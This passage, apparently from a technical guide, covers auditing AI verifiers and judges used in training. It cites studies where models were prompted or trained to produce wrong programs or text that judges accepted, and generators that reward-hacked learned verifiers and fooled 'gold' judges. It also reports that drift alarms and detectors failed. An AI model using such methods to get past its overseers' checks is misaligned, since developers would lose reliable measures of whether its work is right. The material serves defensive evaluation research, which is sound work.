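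Their other results show how low such a figure can be. When Sonnet answered the same 198 questions honestly, its first answer was wrong on 47, and Haiku accepted 7 of those unchanged (15%). On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, Haiku accepted 134 of 417 wrong first answers (32%) and 24 of 96 right ones (25%), so Youden's J was negative. The honest wrong answers were probably to questions that were also hard for Haiku, whereas the deceptive runs included many questions on which Haiku could detect a mistake.

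Reddy M and Karmakar had a similar result when they asked a model for subtly wrong programs. Most of what it wrote was right, and the judge scored these programs 0.21 below their true score on average. They then took 32 ordinary samples per problem and picked the one that the judge overrated most. Those programs scored 0.53 above their true score. An audit should therefore search honest outputs as well as deceptive ones. A developer should also confirm that an attacker's outputs are wrong before counting the verifier's rejections as successes.

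Rajan's audit measured how often a language model could get a wrong program past the tests in software repair tasks. The first version, from June 2026, reported successful attacks on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which it gives as 28.5%. For R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks for software agents, it reported a success rate of 25.0%, or 4 of 16 tasks. Rajan had sampled 20 R2E-Gym tasks but counted only the 16 that gave a usable result.

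These are shares of tasks, not false positive rates. A task counts as hackable if its tests accept at least one wrong program, whether they accept one attempt in three or all of them. The shares also depend on the attacker. One attempt per task succeeded on 9 of the 49 tasks, and two more rounds that used the failure logs succeeded on five more.

Rajan later corrected the result for SWE-bench Verified. Three of the 14 "wrong" programs had passed only because they contained the correct fix, which leaves 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. In the corrected paper, Rajan also tested a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was shown part of the correct fix. The attacker produced wrong programs that passed on 28 of the 49 tasks in one run, and on 35 in at least one of three runs. Without the fix, its success rate was 32.0%. All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's twelve software projects, so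 even the corrected figures may not represent the whole benchmark.

A trained attacker takes more resources but is closer to what the verifier will face. Kirchner and colleagues trained such attackers and counted the steps they needed to succeed. A developer should also fix an acceptance threshold and record the FPR throughout the attack, because the step count doesn't measure it. The attacker needs to be new, because the verifier was already trained on the old one's outputs. It also needs enough training, because some of the planted biases that Gupta and Joshi describe took hundreds of steps to exploit.

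### Outputs from earlier and unrelated generators

Outputs from earlier generators test whether the verifier has forgotten how to catch old mistakes, as the discriminators in the GAN experiments did. The developer should save a sample of outputs in every round, because recreating an old generator later may be impossible. Outputs from unrelated generators test whether the verifier learned to judge correctness or only to recognize one model's habits.

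In Rajan's work on DeepSWE 1.1, another benchmark of software tasks, ordinary outputs exposed verifier errors that a directed attack had missed. One attempt at the attack in each of two settings found accepted wrong programs on 9 of 112 tasks. The audit then left out the tasks it had already fixed or excluded and examined 1,344 accepted programs by five leading models. It confirmed that 12 of them, on eight tasks, were wrong.

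The 12 programs are 0.9% of the accepted programs examined. This figure is 1 minus precision, not a false positive rate. The true share may be higher because the audit included only differences that could be demonstrated by running the programs and were classed as wrong in several model reviews. No person labelled these cases.

### Repairing what a search finds

A developer who finds a wrong output that the verifier accepts can add a check or train the verifier on the example, but neither fix is reliable without further testing. In Rajan's repair experiment, a language model wrote new tests to block successful attacks, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected the correct program. When nothing checked for this error, a judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight vulnerable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

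A faulty audit program can also make it look as though the verifier has blocked an attack. One of Rajan's scripts silently dropped the parts of a program change that it couldn't apply and ran the tests anyway. A verifier that rejects a partly applied attack might still accept the complete one. After each repair, the developer should check that the verifier accepts the correct output and rejects the complete attack, and should count technical failures separately.

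Gupta and Joshi report a more successful repair. Researchers found short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives during generator training fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search against the repaired judges found text that produced false positive rates of 8.75% to 31%. Retesting with only the old examples would have missed this text, so a repaired verifier needs a new search.

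### Checks during use

The following checks can help to show when an audit has gone out of date:

| Check | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Compare verdicts with a hidden labelled set | Tested as a measurement in several training experiments |
| Track FPR and FNR separately | Measured in experiments; routine reporting is a recommendation |
| Raise an alarm when acceptance rises without accuracy | A proposal; a related alarm failed its first test |
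| Include easily exploited "canary" problems | A proposal |
| Audit outputs throughout a training run | Used in practice, without a comparison run |
| Repeat the audit after any update to either model | A proposal, supported by evidence that error rates move |

A developer can build a hidden labelled set by keeping problems with trusted answers out of both models' training, then check new outputs on them at regular intervals. Zhou's hidden answer key revealed a rising FPR in this way. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses an exact verifier to score every training output while weaker verifiers supply the reward. When the exact score was the reward, true performance on held-out tasks rose from 0.731 to 0.871 in 150 steps. When the reward came from a verifier that checked only the final decision, performance fell to 0.714. Nearly all outputs soon passed that check, so 137 of the 150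 steps provided no training signal. A developer who saw only the verdicts could have concluded that the model had mastered the task.

The labels should come from a different kind of evidence, and another language-model judge may not provide it. Gupta and Joshi describe a generator, trained against a reasoning judge, whose outputs also fooled the "gold" judge the researchers used to check progress.

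A verifier's false positive rate can change without a significant change in its overall agreement with the labels. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used labelled examples to rewrite a frozen judge's instructions. With the new instructions, the judge's false positive rate on tool-using agents was 0.115, compared with 0.173 for a judge with generic instructions, but overall agreement with the labels didn't differ significantly. The difference in false positive rate comes from only three cases, so it is weak evidence for the new instructions.

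A developer can set an alarm to trigger when the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy grows. In Zhou's main experiment, this gap grew from 0.51 to 0.74. With 200 labelled outputs at each measurement, the margin of error on the change would be about ±0.10, so the rise of 0.23 would be clear. With 50 at each measurement, the margin would be about ±0.19, and the developer could easily miss a smaller rise.

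The gap between the verifier's acceptance rate and the generator's accuracy can hide a rising false positive rate (FPR) when the generator is also improving. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.80 and the FPR rises from 0.10 to 0.50, while the true positive rate stays at 0.95. The gap falls from 0.07 to 0.06, so an alarm on the gap doesn't go off even though the FPR is five times as high. A second alarm on the FPR would catch this, but it needs enough wrong outputs to estimate the rate, and these become scarcer as accuracy rises.

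Alarms also need testing before anyone relies on them. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a generator with GRPO against a frozen learned verifier, and the true reward fell by 90% while the verifier's score rose. Their preregistered criterion for a drift alarm failed its first test. Refitting the verifier on trusted labels for 10% of outputs left the true reward six times as high as with the frozen verifier.

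Alarms that flag only unusual outputs can also miss attacks that look normal. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested several detectors of attacks on models that score reasoning step by step. The best had an area under the ROC curve of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. One method detected almost nothing because the attacks looked like the honest reasoning used to calibrate it. Moya and colleagues' proof implies that an alarm without trusted labels can't establish whether accepted outputs are right.

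Canary problems have verifiers that are deliberately easy to exploit, so a generator that starts seeking loopholes might be detected there first. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* presents their effectiveness as an open question. A generator could exploit an error elsewhere without exploiting the canaries, so unexploited canaries wouldn't be enough to show that a verifier has no exploitable errors.

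Repeated audits have more practical support. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, audited its training environments before launch and continued to examine the agents' outputs during the run. It reports 305 fixes across 114 code repositories, including some for environments that leaked the answers. An initial audit can therefore miss many faults, but no comparison run omitted the later audits, so how much they improved the agents is unknown.

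The developer should run a new audit after any change to either model's weights or prompt, to the acceptance threshold, or to the software that runs the checks. Such changes happen every round in adversarial self-play, so a full search each time would take a lot of compute. The developer could instead rerun the planted errors, the mutations and every previously accepted wrong output after each round, and train a new attacker only for versions that will supply rewards or judge outputs outside the loop.
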